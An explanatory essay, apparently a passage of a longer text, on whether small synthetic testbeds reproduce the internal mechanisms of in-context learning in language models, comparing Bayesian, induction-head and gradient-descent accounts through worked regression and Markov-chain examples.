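# Whether a testbed that reproduces few-shot behaviour shares a language model's mechanisms

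## Few-shot behaviour, testbeds and the inference from one to the other

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a new task from examples or other text in its prompt, while the model's weights stay unchanged. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and a pretrained language model has learned to do this from a large body of natural text. Researchers want to know which internal steps produce in-context learning. Large pretrained models are hard to analyse, so many researchers instead study a testbed, which is a small model that they train from scratch on controlled, usually synthetic data to stand in for the large one. Even if the testbed responds to prompts much as the large model does, this alone does not show that the two work alike inside, because quite different internal steps can give the same answers.

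The most common prompt in this research is the few-shot prompt, which consists of a few input-output pairs followed by an input with no output, for instance "sea: mer; bread: pain; house:". A capable model continues with "maison", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. Few-shot accuracy is the share of such prompts that the model completes correctly.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, on six simple tasks of this kind, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses. They kept only the queries that the model got right after ten examples. Without any examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% of these correctly. When the outputs in the examples were shuffled so that the pairs no longer followed a rule, it answered 39.1% correctly. The examples therefore probably do more than convey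 the rule, since even wrong pairs show what sort of word should come next.

A regularity of this kind, which one can measure without looking inside the model, is a behavioural signature. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also use the name "in-context learning" for a second signature, which is that models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measure it as the prediction error at the 500th token minus the error at the 50th. They chose this definition for its generality and concede that it does not isolate specific behaviours. Evidence about one signature need not apply to the other.

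### The inside of a transformer

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed there so far. Researchers call these vectors, as they pass through the layers, the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to it. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, and at the last position it determines the prediction of the next token.

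Two kinds of component contribute to the sum. A multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the positions up to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there to the current vector. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so 448 heads. Heads in higher layers read what heads in lower layers have written, so two heads can jointly carry out a step that neither could do alone.

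Because each part adds its own term, a researcher can remove or replace one term and let the rest of the computation run. Removing or neutralising a part is called ablation. To ablate a head, the researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how far accuracy falls. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) focused on the average because a zero may push the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, in which case a fall in accuracy is weak evidence about what the head does.

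Patching replaces an internal activation with one from a run on a different input. Todd and colleagues ran the model on correct few-shot prompts for a task and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then ran the model on a prompt with shuffled outputs, where it tends to fail, and overwrote one head's output with its recorded average. If this raises the probability of the correct answer, the head carries information about the task. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by their effect.

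### Kinds of testbed

When a pretrained model gives the French for "house", it is hard to tell whether it learned the rule from the prompt or the prompt only steered it towards something it had absorbed in training. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, give this as a reason for using synthetic tasks. They add the practical reason that pretrained models differ in size, length of training and quality of data all at once, while a researcher who trains every model from scratch controls all of these.

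In the regression testbed, the researcher draws a new linear rule for each prompt, in the form of a random list of coefficients, then draws random inputs and uses the coefficients to compute each output as a weighted sum of the input's entries. The model reads alternating inputs and outputs and has to predict the output for the last input. Because the coefficients change with every prompt, memorising them doesn't help. The models are tiny. The largest that Lee and colleagues trained for their regression, recall and classification tasks had about 530,000 parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as GPT-J.

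A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. These probabilities are listed in a transition table. In a Markov-chain testbed, each training sequence comes from a chain with its own randomly drawn table, so the model can predict well only if it estimates the table from the symbols it has already read, for example by counting which ones have followed the current symbol.

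In a hidden Markov model, the chain runs over states that the reader cannot see, and each state emits a visible symbol. A testbed built on a mixture of hidden Markov models picks one of them and generates a whole document from it, so working out which one was picked helps predict the rest of the document.

In the regression testbed, every training sequence is itself a few-shot prompt, so training rewards few-shot learning directly. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, instead train on continuous documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and the few-shot format appears only at test time. This setup is closer to that of a pretrained language model.

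### Four accounts of what happens inside

On the Bayesian account, a language model learns an implicit set of possible tasks or kinds of document during training, and the examples in the prompt are evidence about which one applies. The model weights each possibility by how well it explains the prompt, then averages their predictions using those weights. As examples accumulate, one possibility gets most of the weight. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with biographies, which tend to move from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt that lists people with their nationalities is an odd text, but "biography" still explains it better than the alternatives, so the model infers "biography" and predicts a nationality after the next name. The account describes what the model computes but doesn't specify which parts of the model compute it.

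The induction-head proposal concerns a model's components, specifically attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text contains "the cat sat" and later "the cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. As Olsson and colleagues describe the circuit, it takes two heads in different layers. The head in the lower layer adds information to each position about which token came just before, and the head in the higher layer uses this information to find the position that followed the earlier occurrence. Models with a single layer do not form induction heads. The copying rule works for any tokens, including random strings. Olsson and colleagues also hypothesise, more boldly, that similar circuits, which match tokens that are alike rather than identical, are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They call their evidence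 for this preliminary and indirect.

Gradient descent trains neural networks by changing their weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on some examples. The hypothesis of implicit gradient descent is that a forward pass (one run of the model over a prompt, with its weights fixed) computes what such steps on the prompt's examples would compute. The hypothesis developed around the regression testbed. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) list several works which suggest that attention may mimic optimisation algorithms, and two which prove that, for one layer of a simplified, linear form of attention, the weights that do best at regression prompts carry out one step of a rescaled gradient descent. The proof covers one layer and one family of tasks, a much simpler setting than a pretrained model translating words.

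Function vectors come from work on pretrained models. Todd and colleagues took the ten attention heads of GPT-J that scored highest in their patching test, averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, and summed the averages into a single vector. Adding that vector to the residual stream raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled outputs. The vector represents the task and triggers it, and later layers carry it out. The ten heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, as induction heads would, but not all of them behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

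Some of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. For example, a model could use induction heads to weigh tasks in a Bayesian way. But copying a matched token and taking a gradient step are competing explanations of the steps the model carries out.

### GINC, a worked case

Xie and colleagues built the Generative IN-Context learning dataset, GINC, to show few-shot learning arising from a training distribution that they fully controlled. The data come from a mixture of five hidden Markov models, which they call concepts. Each hidden state combines an entity (like Einstein) and a property (like nationality), and the pair determines the visible token through a ten-by-ten lookup table. All concepts share this table but differ in which property tends to follow which. Within a document, the entity changes slowly, with a probability of at least 0.9 of staying the same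 at each step, while the property changes quickly, much as a paragraph about one person covers several facts about them. The training set has 1,000 documents and about ten million tokens.

To make a few-shot prompt, the authors pick a concept and a starting property, let the chain run for a few tokens from a random entity, add a separator, and repeat with new entities. The last example lacks its final token, which the model must supply. Such a prompt is unnatural text because it jumps between entities in ways that documents seldom do.

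Alongside the data, the paper proves that a model that fits the training distribution exactly will approach the best possible few-shot predictions as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples. The researchers then trained GPT-2-style transformers on GINC and looked for behaviours that others had seen in large models.

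Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as expected from the theory. It also rose with model size. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 4, 12 and 16 layers reached 60.2%, 81.2% and 84.7%, and the two larger ones had the same error on held-out documents. However, the gain from 12 to 16 layers is smaller than its uncertainty, and it disappears with a vocabulary of 150 (98.4% and 98.1%). Each set of four examples was tested in all 24 possible orders, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set, much as in GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. In one setting, with more predictable transitions and twelve concepts, accuracy was higher without examples than with a few, as it is for GPT-3 on some datasets.

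The few-shot behaviour depended on the training data. A model trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples in the prompt. Few-shot learning also failed when the model was trained on random sequences containing every possible transition, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The last result suggests that the model selects among tasks it saw in training rather than learning new ones.

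Xie and colleagues concluded from this work that in-context learning in language models generally is implicit Bayesian inference, in which the pretrained model infers a latent concept when it makes a prediction. They call the work a first step, and they ran one test on GPT-3. Their theory implies that longer examples should help even when the test items are short. On a filtered part of LAMBADA, a word-completion benchmark, five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy and five short ones gave 69.8%, a difference in the predicted direction but of less than one percentage point. Repeating the five short examples to fill ten prompt slots gave 69.6%, so prompt length alone did not help.

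Xie and colleagues' theory does not explain the behaviours in which GINC most resembles GPT-3. They leave the effect of model size as an open question, because the theory deals only with the training distribution and assumes that the model has already fitted it. They report the effects of example order and of zero examples as further parallels with GPT-3, and guess that the latter arises because the odd format of the prompt distracts the model at first. So not every match with GPT-3 confirms the Bayesian account.

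### Learning in context without attention heads

Xie and colleagues also trained LSTMs on GINC. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads tokens one at a time and stores what it retains in a fixed-size memory. It has no attention heads, and therefore no induction heads. Its few-shot accuracy still rose with the number and length of examples, and it beat the transformers at every vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, it reached 95.8%, against 84.7% for the largest transformer, which had four times as many parameters. The LSTM was slightly worse than the two larger transformers at predicting held-out documents, so better performance on the training task did not always mean higher few-shot accuracy. Xie and colleagues suspect that LSTMs do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models.

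Park and colleagues reran GINC and compared it with RegBench, a testbed in which the model must infer the grammar of an artificial language from sample strings and then continue correctly. They included Mamba, a more recent design (a state-space model) that also compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state. The table gives accuracies in percent, with Xie and colleagues' figures for a 12-layer transformer in the top row.

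| Test | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINC, vocabulary 100, original run | 95.8 | not tested | 84.6 |
| GINC, vocabulary 100, rerun | 96.4 | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| RegBench, 15 passes over the training data | 51.0 | 69.4 | 92.6 |
| RegBench, 120 passes | 73.5 | 87.8 | 98.9 |

The ranking of the architectures reverses between the two testbeds. (The transformer's 92.6% comes from the paper that introduced RegBench.) Park and colleagues remark that transformers usually beat LSTMs on real language, so it remains unclear how results on GINC translate. *MesaNet* (2025) introduced a recurrent architecture that matches transformers on RegBench, so RegBench does not show that the task needs attention either. On other tasks, transformers did no better than guessing at sparse parity, where the output depends on the signs of two hidden entries of the input, while Mamba solved it easily.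 Mamba failed to retrieve vectors from its context, which transformers do almost perfectly.

Lee and colleagues compared thirteen architectures, from plain recurrent and convolutional networks to two transformers, on recall, regression and classification. All of them learned in context at the easier settings, but the good recurrent runs were hard to replicate and depended on a few lucky combinations of training settings. A failure can also be due to luck. An earlier group had reported that recurrent networks cannot learn to classify images in context, but Lee and colleagues searched much more widely and found runs in which they do.

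Lee and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories and prompted them with pairs of sentences in which, for example, a girl hurts her knee and is sad, or plays with friends and is happy. For nearly every architecture, accuracy improved with more examples and soon levelled off, as it would in few-shot learning, but most models failed when they swapped "happy" and "sad" throughout the prompt. Lee and colleagues think accuracy had improved because the models shifted probability onto the two answer words, and that the models learned little about the relation between the sentences.

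In *Tasklets*, the most recent and widest of these comparisons, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested 24 architectures on 16 synthetic tasks. They did this partly because earlier studies had tested the same capability with slightly different tasks and had given the same task several names, which makes direct comparison harder. They caution that success on one task does not establish the broader capability. The same caution applies to comparing a testbed with a language model, where the tasks differ more.

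The gap between behaviour and internals also appears among pretrained models. Wang and colleagues examined seven, each with between one and one and a half billion parameters: three transformers, Mamba, Mamba2, and two hybrids of attention and state-space layers. Few-shot performance was broadly similar, though Mamba2 and one hybrid gained little from correct examples on tasks such as sentiment classification. When the answers were consistently relabelled, all seven models learned the new labels from the prompt. The researchers then searched six of the models for function-vector heads, treating the heads of state-space layers like attention heads in the four models that have them. On recall tasks such as naming capital cities, injecting the vectors improved the performance of most of the six but had little effect on Mamba2, and in the hybrids the effect came mainly from the attention layers.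 Wang and colleagues speculate that Mamba2 learns in context by some other mechanism, but the result could also mean that a method designed for attention heads misses whatever produces in-context learning in Mamba2.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The GINC case mixes claims of different strength, and it helps to give them names.

The *possibility claim* is that a given mechanism can produce the behaviour. A proof or a construction by hand is enough to establish it, without any training. One example is the result that one layer of linear attention can perform a gradient step on regression prompts. Xie and colleagues' theorem is another, though it concerns a prediction rule and does not specify the parts that would carry it out.

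The *testbed claim* is that the mechanism does produce the behaviour in the trained small model. Supporting it requires looking inside that model, or at least intervening on it. Changing the training data, as Xie and colleagues did, shows which features of the data the behaviour needs but does not identify the network's internal steps.

The *language-model claim* is that the mechanism behind few-shot behaviour in the testbed also produces it in a pretrained model such as GPT-3. Supporting this claim requires at least some evidence from the pretrained model.

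A behavioural match is a similarity between two sets of outputs. If researchers have already established which mechanism the testbed uses, the match directly supports the possibility claim by showing that this mechanism can produce the signatures. Otherwise, it shows only that some network trained on such data can behave this way. Comparing the testbed with GPT-3 does not support the testbed claim, because GPT-3's outputs contain no information about the inside of a different network.

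A match between a testbed's behaviour and a language model's is evidence for one mechanism over another in the language model only to the extent that the other mechanism would not have produced the same behaviour. Accuracy that rises with the number of examples is nearly worthless as evidence, because an LSTM, a transformer and (if Lee and colleagues are right) a model that merely narrows down the answer words all show it. A mismatch can be more informative. If a mechanism implies some behaviour that the language model lacks, that is evidence against the mechanism in the language model, unless size or training data explain the difference.

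The LSTM result is compatible with the Bayesian account if "implicit Bayesian inference" describes a model's predictions, since an LSTM and a transformer may both approximate the same Bayesian prediction through different mechanisms. But the result means that we cannot infer any particular mechanism, including attention heads, from the signatures.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and graded their evidence by model size. For small attention-only models, they judged the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning to be strong and causal, because they could remove the heads and measure the effect. For large models, they judged it to be medium and correlational. To connect the two, they argued that many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same.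 This is a more careful inference from testbed to language model than the GINC argument, because it rests on a series of models rather than a single small-scale case. It is still an inference, and they pointed out that the correlations could have other causes.

Some uses of a testbed don't require it to share a language model's mechanisms. Xie and colleagues value GINC because it allows predictions about large models from small experiments, and their prediction that longer examples help GPT-3 proved correct without anyone examining GPT-3's internals. A researcher who only wants to predict how accuracy changes with the prompt can ignore mechanism. They still need to check the predicted behaviour in the language model, because other results from the same testbed do not transfer. For example, anyone who chose an architecture for a language model by its accuracy on GINC would have chosen the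 LSTM.

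## How Bayesian inference, copying and gradient descent give the same answers

Three of the four accounts of in-context learning imply definite numbers. For any given prompt, one can work out what a Bayesian learner would predict, what an induction head would copy and where a step of gradient descent would lead. On some prompts the numbers are identical, and on many others they are too close for an ordinary experiment to separate. (Function vectors imply no particular number, so they play no part in the comparison.)

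### One coefficient and two examples

In the smallest form of the regression testbed, each output is y = wx + noise, and the model has to infer the single coefficient w. For every prompt, the researcher draws w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is the prior. The noise also has mean 0 and variance 1. One such prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), followed by the query input 3.

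A Bayesian learner weighs every possible w by its prior probability and by how well it explains the examples. The prior contributes a factor exp(−w²/2), and each example a factor exp(−(y − wx)²/2). Multiplied together, they give the exponential of minus one half of

w² + (2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 6w² − 16w + 13.

This parabola is lowest at w = 8/6, so the posterior (the distribution over w given the examples) is a normal distribution centred on 8/6, or about 1.33. The best prediction for the query is 3 × 8/6 = 4.

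Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It involves no probabilities and picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a constant times w². With a constant of 1, that is the same parabola, so the answer is the same. In general, when the coefficients and noise are normally distributed, ridge regression reproduces the posterior mean if the constant equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*).

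Gradient descent starts from a guess, here w = 0. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, its slope at zero is minus the sum of the products xy, which is −(1×2 + 2×3) = −8. A step of size 1/6 therefore moves w from 0 to 8/6. (Some papers divide the loss by the number of examples, in which case the same step has size 1/3.)

All three procedures add up the products xy, which gives 8, and can differ only in what they multiply that sum by. The posterior mean is the sum divided by one plus the sum of x², while the gradient step is the sum times a step size chosen beforehand.

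| Examples | Sum of xy | Sum of x² | Posterior mean, ridge with penalty 1 | One step of size 1/6 | Least squares, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 3) | 8 | 5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| (1, −1), (2, 2) | 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A gradient step of size 1/6 gives the same answer as the Bayesian learner whenever the squared inputs sum to 5, whatever the outputs are. On (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the squared inputs sum to 2, it gives 0.5, half the posterior mean of 1.0. The step size that matches the Bayesian learner, 1/(sum of x² + 1), is also the posterior variance, which measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about w. Using a fixed step size therefore amounts to treating every prompt as equally informative.

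Some testbeds make every prompt equally informative by design. Suppose all inputs are either 1 or −1 and every prompt has N examples. The squared inputs then always sum to N, and a single gradient step of size 1/(N + 1) gives the posterior mean on every prompt the testbed can produce. No measurement of outputs on these prompts could distinguish the two procedures. If the inputs are instead normally distributed with variance 1 and each prompt has 100 examples, the sum of squares is around 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the result of a well-chosen fixed step typically differs from the posterior mean by about a tenth.

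On the prompt (1, 1), (1, 2), gradient descent on the penalised loss with steps of size 1/6 goes through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and approaches the posterior mean of 1.0. Without the penalty, it goes through 0.5, 0.83 and 1.06 towards the least-squares answer of 1.5, so stopping after three steps happens to give a value near the Bayesian answer. Choosing the step size, the penalty and the number of steps after seeing the outputs can bring gradient descent close to a Bayesian prediction on most prompts. The claim that the model does gradient descent is therefore testable only if these are fixed in advance.

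### How an attention head takes a gradient step

An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying two vectors, a query computed at the current position and a key computed at the earlier one. It then adds up a third vector, the value, from each earlier position, weighted by the scores. In a standard transformer, the softmax function first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores.

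*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that make one linear attention head perform exactly one gradient step. Each token holds an input and its output together, so the prompt above becomes (1, 2), (2, 3) and, for the query, (3, 0). The keys and queries are the inputs. When the starting guess is w = 0, the values are the outputs with their signs reversed. At the query token the scores are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, so the weighted sum of the values is 3×(−2) + 6×(−3) = −24. The head multiplies this sum by a constant in its weights, which acts as the step size. With a constant of 1/6 the result is −4, which the head adds to the 0 in the query token. A final sign change gives the prediction 4.

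The reversed sign lets the construction work over several layers, each performing one step of gradient descent. The same head also updates the example tokens. The output 2 in the first example becomes 2 − 8/6 = 0.67, and the 3 in the second becomes 3 − 16/6 = 0.33. These are the errors that remain after one gradient step. A second layer with the same weights acts on these errors instead of the original outputs and moves the prediction from 4 to 4.67. Two steps of ordinary gradient descent on the unpenalised loss give exactly the same number.

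To test whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on noise-free prompts with ten examples and ten coefficients. It reached the same loss as a single gradient step with the best step size. After one correction for scale, the trained weights were close enough to the constructed ones that the match was visible by eye, and a model halfway between the two had the same loss as either. The testbed claim requires this kind of comparison, which looks inside the trained model.

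The match with gradient descent weakens as the model gets closer to a real transformer. Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe these networks only with a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step and has an extra parameter to tune. A single softmax head could not match a gradient step, but two came closer because they learned weights whose unwanted parts nearly cancel. The researchers expect results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

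There is also a proof for one linear layer. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights give the smallest average error when inputs are normally distributed and outputs are noise-free. These weights carry out one step of the rescaled gradient descent mentioned earlier, technically called preconditioned gradient descent, whose step size may differ between directions of the input. When all directions have variance 1, the formula reduces to a single step size of 1/(n + d + 1) for n examples and d coefficients. With one coefficient, the step size is 1/4 for two examples and 1/22 for twenty.

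This step size depends on the distribution of prompts and is the same for every prompt of a given length. A single linear layer cannot do better, because it can only add and multiply the entries of the tokens, while the posterior mean requires dividing by a quantity that varies with the prompt, so the optimal layer uses an average instead. For several layers, Ahn and colleagues prove only that certain weight settings, which correspond to preconditioned gradient steps, are points where the training loss is flat. The proof leaves open whether other solutions do better, but in their experiments with three layers, training ended up at the predicted weights.

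The limit on one linear layer does not apply to transformers in general. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can compute the ridge prediction to any desired precision, which for linear problems brings it close to the best possible Bayesian prediction. Since transformers can be constructed either to take gradient steps or to make near-Bayesian predictions, a trained model that does well on regression prompts could be using either method.

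### Counting in a Markov chain

For Markov chains, the comparison is between copying and Bayesian inference. Suppose the chain has two states, A and B, and the current state is A. Earlier in the sequence, A occurred four times, and B followed it three times.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, describe what an induction head does here. The last position attends equally to all positions whose preceding token was A, and averages the tokens it finds there. Three of the four are B, so the head predicts B with probability 0.75. It copies from every earlier occurrence at once, and the average of the copies is the observed frequency. (The gradient descent in the title is the ordinary training that sets the weights. Nichani and colleagues proved, for a simplified two-layer model, that this training produces the induction head.)

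A Bayesian learner who starts with a flat prior over p, the probability that B follows A, multiplies it by p³(1 − p), the probability of the observed transitions. After normalisation, the mean of this distribution is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 4/6, or about 0.67. The flat prior has the same effect as observing one extra transition from A to B and one from A to another token. If B followed A in 30 of 40 cases, the head would still predict 0.75, and the Bayesian learner would predict 31/42, or about 0.74. The gap between the two predictions falls from 0.083 to 0.012, and it keeps shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations.

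Few-shot accuracy would not reveal even the larger gap, because it measures only whether the model's top answer is correct. Both learners rank B first when 3 of 4 transitions go to B. With two states and a uniform prior, they agree on the top answer for any counts, since adding one observation to each side never changes which side is ahead. A researcher has to compare the predicted probabilities on short sequences to see any difference.

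The result also depends on the prior. Nichani and colleagues drew the transition tables in their experiments from a family of distributions with one adjustable parameter. In the two-state case, a parameter of 1 gives the uniform prior, and smaller values favour chains that are nearly predictable. The parameter acts as a number of extra observations added to each transition's count. With a value of 0.1, the Bayesian prediction for a transition seen 3 times out of 4 is 3.1/4.2 = 31/42, or about 0.74. As the parameter approaches zero, the prediction approaches the induction head's 0.75, so copying with averaging is the limiting case of Bayesian inference with a very weak prior.

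With other priors, the Bayesian prediction moves away from the observed frequency as evidence accumulates. Suppose that the training data contained only two chains, in which A leads to B with probability 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. After 3 of 4 transitions to B, a Bayesian learner gives odds of 16 to 1 for the first chain and predicts 13/17, or about 0.76, close to the induction head's 0.75. After 30 of 40, the learner is practically certain of the first chain and predicts 0.80, while the head still predicts 0.75. Xie and colleagues built this kind of prior, a short list of possible tasks, into GINC. Because the Bayesian prediction depends on the prior, an experimenter has to work out which prior the training data imply before comparing the prediction with copying.

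### Reading an induction head as gradient descent

Induction heads match discrete tokens and gradient descent fits a line to numbers, but the two can give the same prediction when the tokens are written as vectors. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and treat each transition as a regression example whose input is the earlier state and whose output is the state that followed. The dot product of two inputs is then 1 if they are the same state and 0 if they differ. After one gradient step from weights of zero, the prediction is the step size times the sum of the outputs, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the current state. If the current state is A, only the four earlier transitions from A count, and their outputs add up to (1, 3). A step size of 1/4 gives (0.25, 0.75), exactly what the induction head produces.

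For the 30 of 40 case, the step size would have to be 1/40. Linear attention cannot make that adjustment, but softmax attention does so automatically because its weights always sum to 1. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) generalise this idea for classification. They show that one softmax attention head can perform a gradient step in which similarity between inputs replaces the plain product, with a step size that adapts to the prompt. The step is smaller when many examples lie near the query, just as 1/40 is smaller than 1/4. They then trained single-head models to classify points on a sphere, with new classes in every prompt, and report that both the linear and the softmax versions learned to do what the constructions predict. Their setting also uses a normalised average, but a final softmax converts the head's scores into probabilities, so the outputs would not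 be literal frequencies like 0.75.

Von Oswald and colleagues connect copying to gradient descent. Their gradient descent construction needs each example's input and output in a single token, but an ordinary prompt puts them in separate tokens. They showed that one attention head can merge the two by copying from the neighbouring position, then trained a two-layer model on prompts with separate tokens. The model matched the performance of one gradient step. Shortly before its error dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position came to depend strongly on the next token, while remaining independent of the others. They interpret this as the first layer joining inputs to outputs and the second layer taking the gradient step. Training worked only with softmax in the first layer.

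The two heads of the induction circuit divide the work in the same way. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that an induction head could be understood as a special case of in-context learning by gradient descent, though they call the two-layer findings preliminary.

The proposal is sound as algebra, but for a single layer it may be less informative than it seems. Any head that weights outputs by how similar their inputs are to the query can be described as taking one gradient step from zero. Statisticians have long used the same formula and call it kernel smoothing, as von Oswald and colleagues point out in an appendix. At this depth, "gradient step", "smoothing" and "soft copying" are names for the same sum. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the smoothing view is limited because it fits only a single layer. With two or more layers, gradient descent also implies that the example tokens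 carry the remaining errors (the 0.67 and 0.33 of the regression prompt) into the next layer. An induction head that copies once and stops has no such step. Describing a deep model's in-context learning as gradient descent is therefore a claim about what its later layers do.

### Function, algorithm and circuit

Akyürek and colleagues borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from how it computes it. For a transformer, it helps to distinguish three levels. The function is the output the model gives for each prompt. The algorithm is the series of intermediate quantities that leads to that output. The circuit is the set of heads and layers that compute those quantities.

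The Bayesian account mainly describes the function a model computes, implicit gradient descent the algorithm, and the induction-head proposal the circuit. One model can satisfy a claim at each level. For example, in a testbed where every prompt has the inputs 1 and 2, a one-layer model could have a head that multiplies the sum of xy by 1/6. Its function is the Bayesian posterior mean, because the squared inputs always sum to 5. Its algorithm is one gradient step from zero, and its circuit is one linear attention head. The Bayesian and gradient-descent descriptions are both correct, so it would be a mistake to ask which one the model "really" implements.

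The levels are not independent, though. Given the examples (1, 1) and (1, 2), the same head outputs 0.5, while the posterior mean is 1.0. The head can still be described as taking a gradient step, but it matches Bayesian inference only on the original prompts. A claim about the function a model computes always applies to a particular range of inputs, and a claim about its algorithm usually implies how the model behaves outside that range.

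Claims at the same level can conflict. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a small stack of transformer layers can take a gradient step, and that another can update the ridge solution exactly for one new example. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the exact method estimates w as 1.0 after the first example and 8/6 after the second. Gradient descent reaches 8/6 in one step that uses both examples together, or approaches it through a series of smaller steps. The final answer is the same, but the intermediate quantities differ, so a model that uses one algorithm is not using the other. Two trained models can also implement the same algorithm with different circuits.

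Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on noisy regression prompts, varied the noise and the prior, and looked for the ridge penalty that best reproduced each model's predictions. In every setting, it was the penalty a Bayesian learner would use. This is strong evidence about the function the models compute, but Akyürek and colleagues say explicitly that it does not settle which algorithm computes it. The function also depended on model size. On noise-free prompts, a single gradient step was the best fit to a one-layer model, though a poor one, while models with eight or more layers matched plain least squares. A small testbed may therefore differ from a larger model even in the function it computes.

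To investigate the algorithm, they trained small networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from the transformer's activations. The sum of the products xy (the 8 in the example, generalised to several coefficients) became readable around layer 7, and the fitted coefficients around layer 12. This is evidence that the model fits a linear rule in stages. It doesn't favour gradient descent over ridge regression, because both compute the sum of xy before the coefficients. The trained model also encoded these quantities in a more complicated way than the constructions in the proofs do, so it did not simply reproduce those constructions.

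### What a match is worth in numbers

Accuracy that rises with more examples is weak evidence for any one mechanism, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that a testbed and a pretrained language model both show this pattern, and the question is how the language model produces it. A model can fit several accounts at different levels, so the hypotheses have to be stated so that they exclude one another. The four hypotheses here are that the main steps behind the model's answers are exact Bayesian updating, gradient steps, copying from similar earlier inputs, or recall from training with no use of the examples. Each starts with a probability of 0.25.

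Next, the researcher estimates how likely the signature would be if each hypothesis were true. Suppose the figures, which are invented but reasonable, are 0.9 for Bayesian updating, 0.9 for gradient steps, 0.8 for copying (which needs earlier inputs that resemble the query) and 0.1 for recall. The researcher then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products, which is 0.675.

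| Hypothesis about the language model | Prior | Probability of the signature | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian updating | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Gradient steps | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Copying | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Recall without the examples | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The match in behaviour nearly rules out recall but barely changes the relative probabilities of Bayesian inference, copying and gradient descent. Even if researchers had examined the testbed's internals and established that it takes gradient steps, the match would raise the probability that the language model does so only from 0.25 to 0.33. Any other reason to think the two models probably share a mechanism, such as similar architecture or training, would have to be reflected in a higher prior.

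Priors matter here because the match changes the probabilities so little. A researcher who begins with 0.6 for gradient steps, 0.2 for Bayesian updating and 0.1 each for copying and recall ends with 0.67 for gradient steps. The whole increase comes at the expense of recall and, very slightly, copying. The odds of gradient steps against Bayesian updating stay at three to one.

The four hypotheses may also not cover every possible mechanism, since LSTMs show rising accuracy without any attention heads. Adding a fifth hypothesis, "some other mechanism", with the same prior as the rest and a likelihood of 0.8, lowers the posterior probability of gradient steps to 0.26.

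Collecting more signatures of the same kind separates the accounts slowly. If a second, independent signature had the same four likelihoods, the posteriors in the original calculation would become 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 and less than 0.01. Signatures are seldom independent, so the gain is usually even smaller. One observation with probability 0.9 under gradient steps and 0.1 under each of the other three accounts would raise the posterior probability of gradient steps from 0.33 to 0.82. Finding such an observation requires inputs on which the accounts disagree, like the regression prompt where one gradient step gives 0.5 and the posterior mean is 1.0.

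## Choosing inputs on which the accounts disagree

To find prompts on which two accounts of in-context learning predict different outputs, a researcher first writes each account as a procedure that returns a number or a set of probabilities. The researcher fixes any adjustable settings before searching for inputs on which the results differ by more than the model's usual error.

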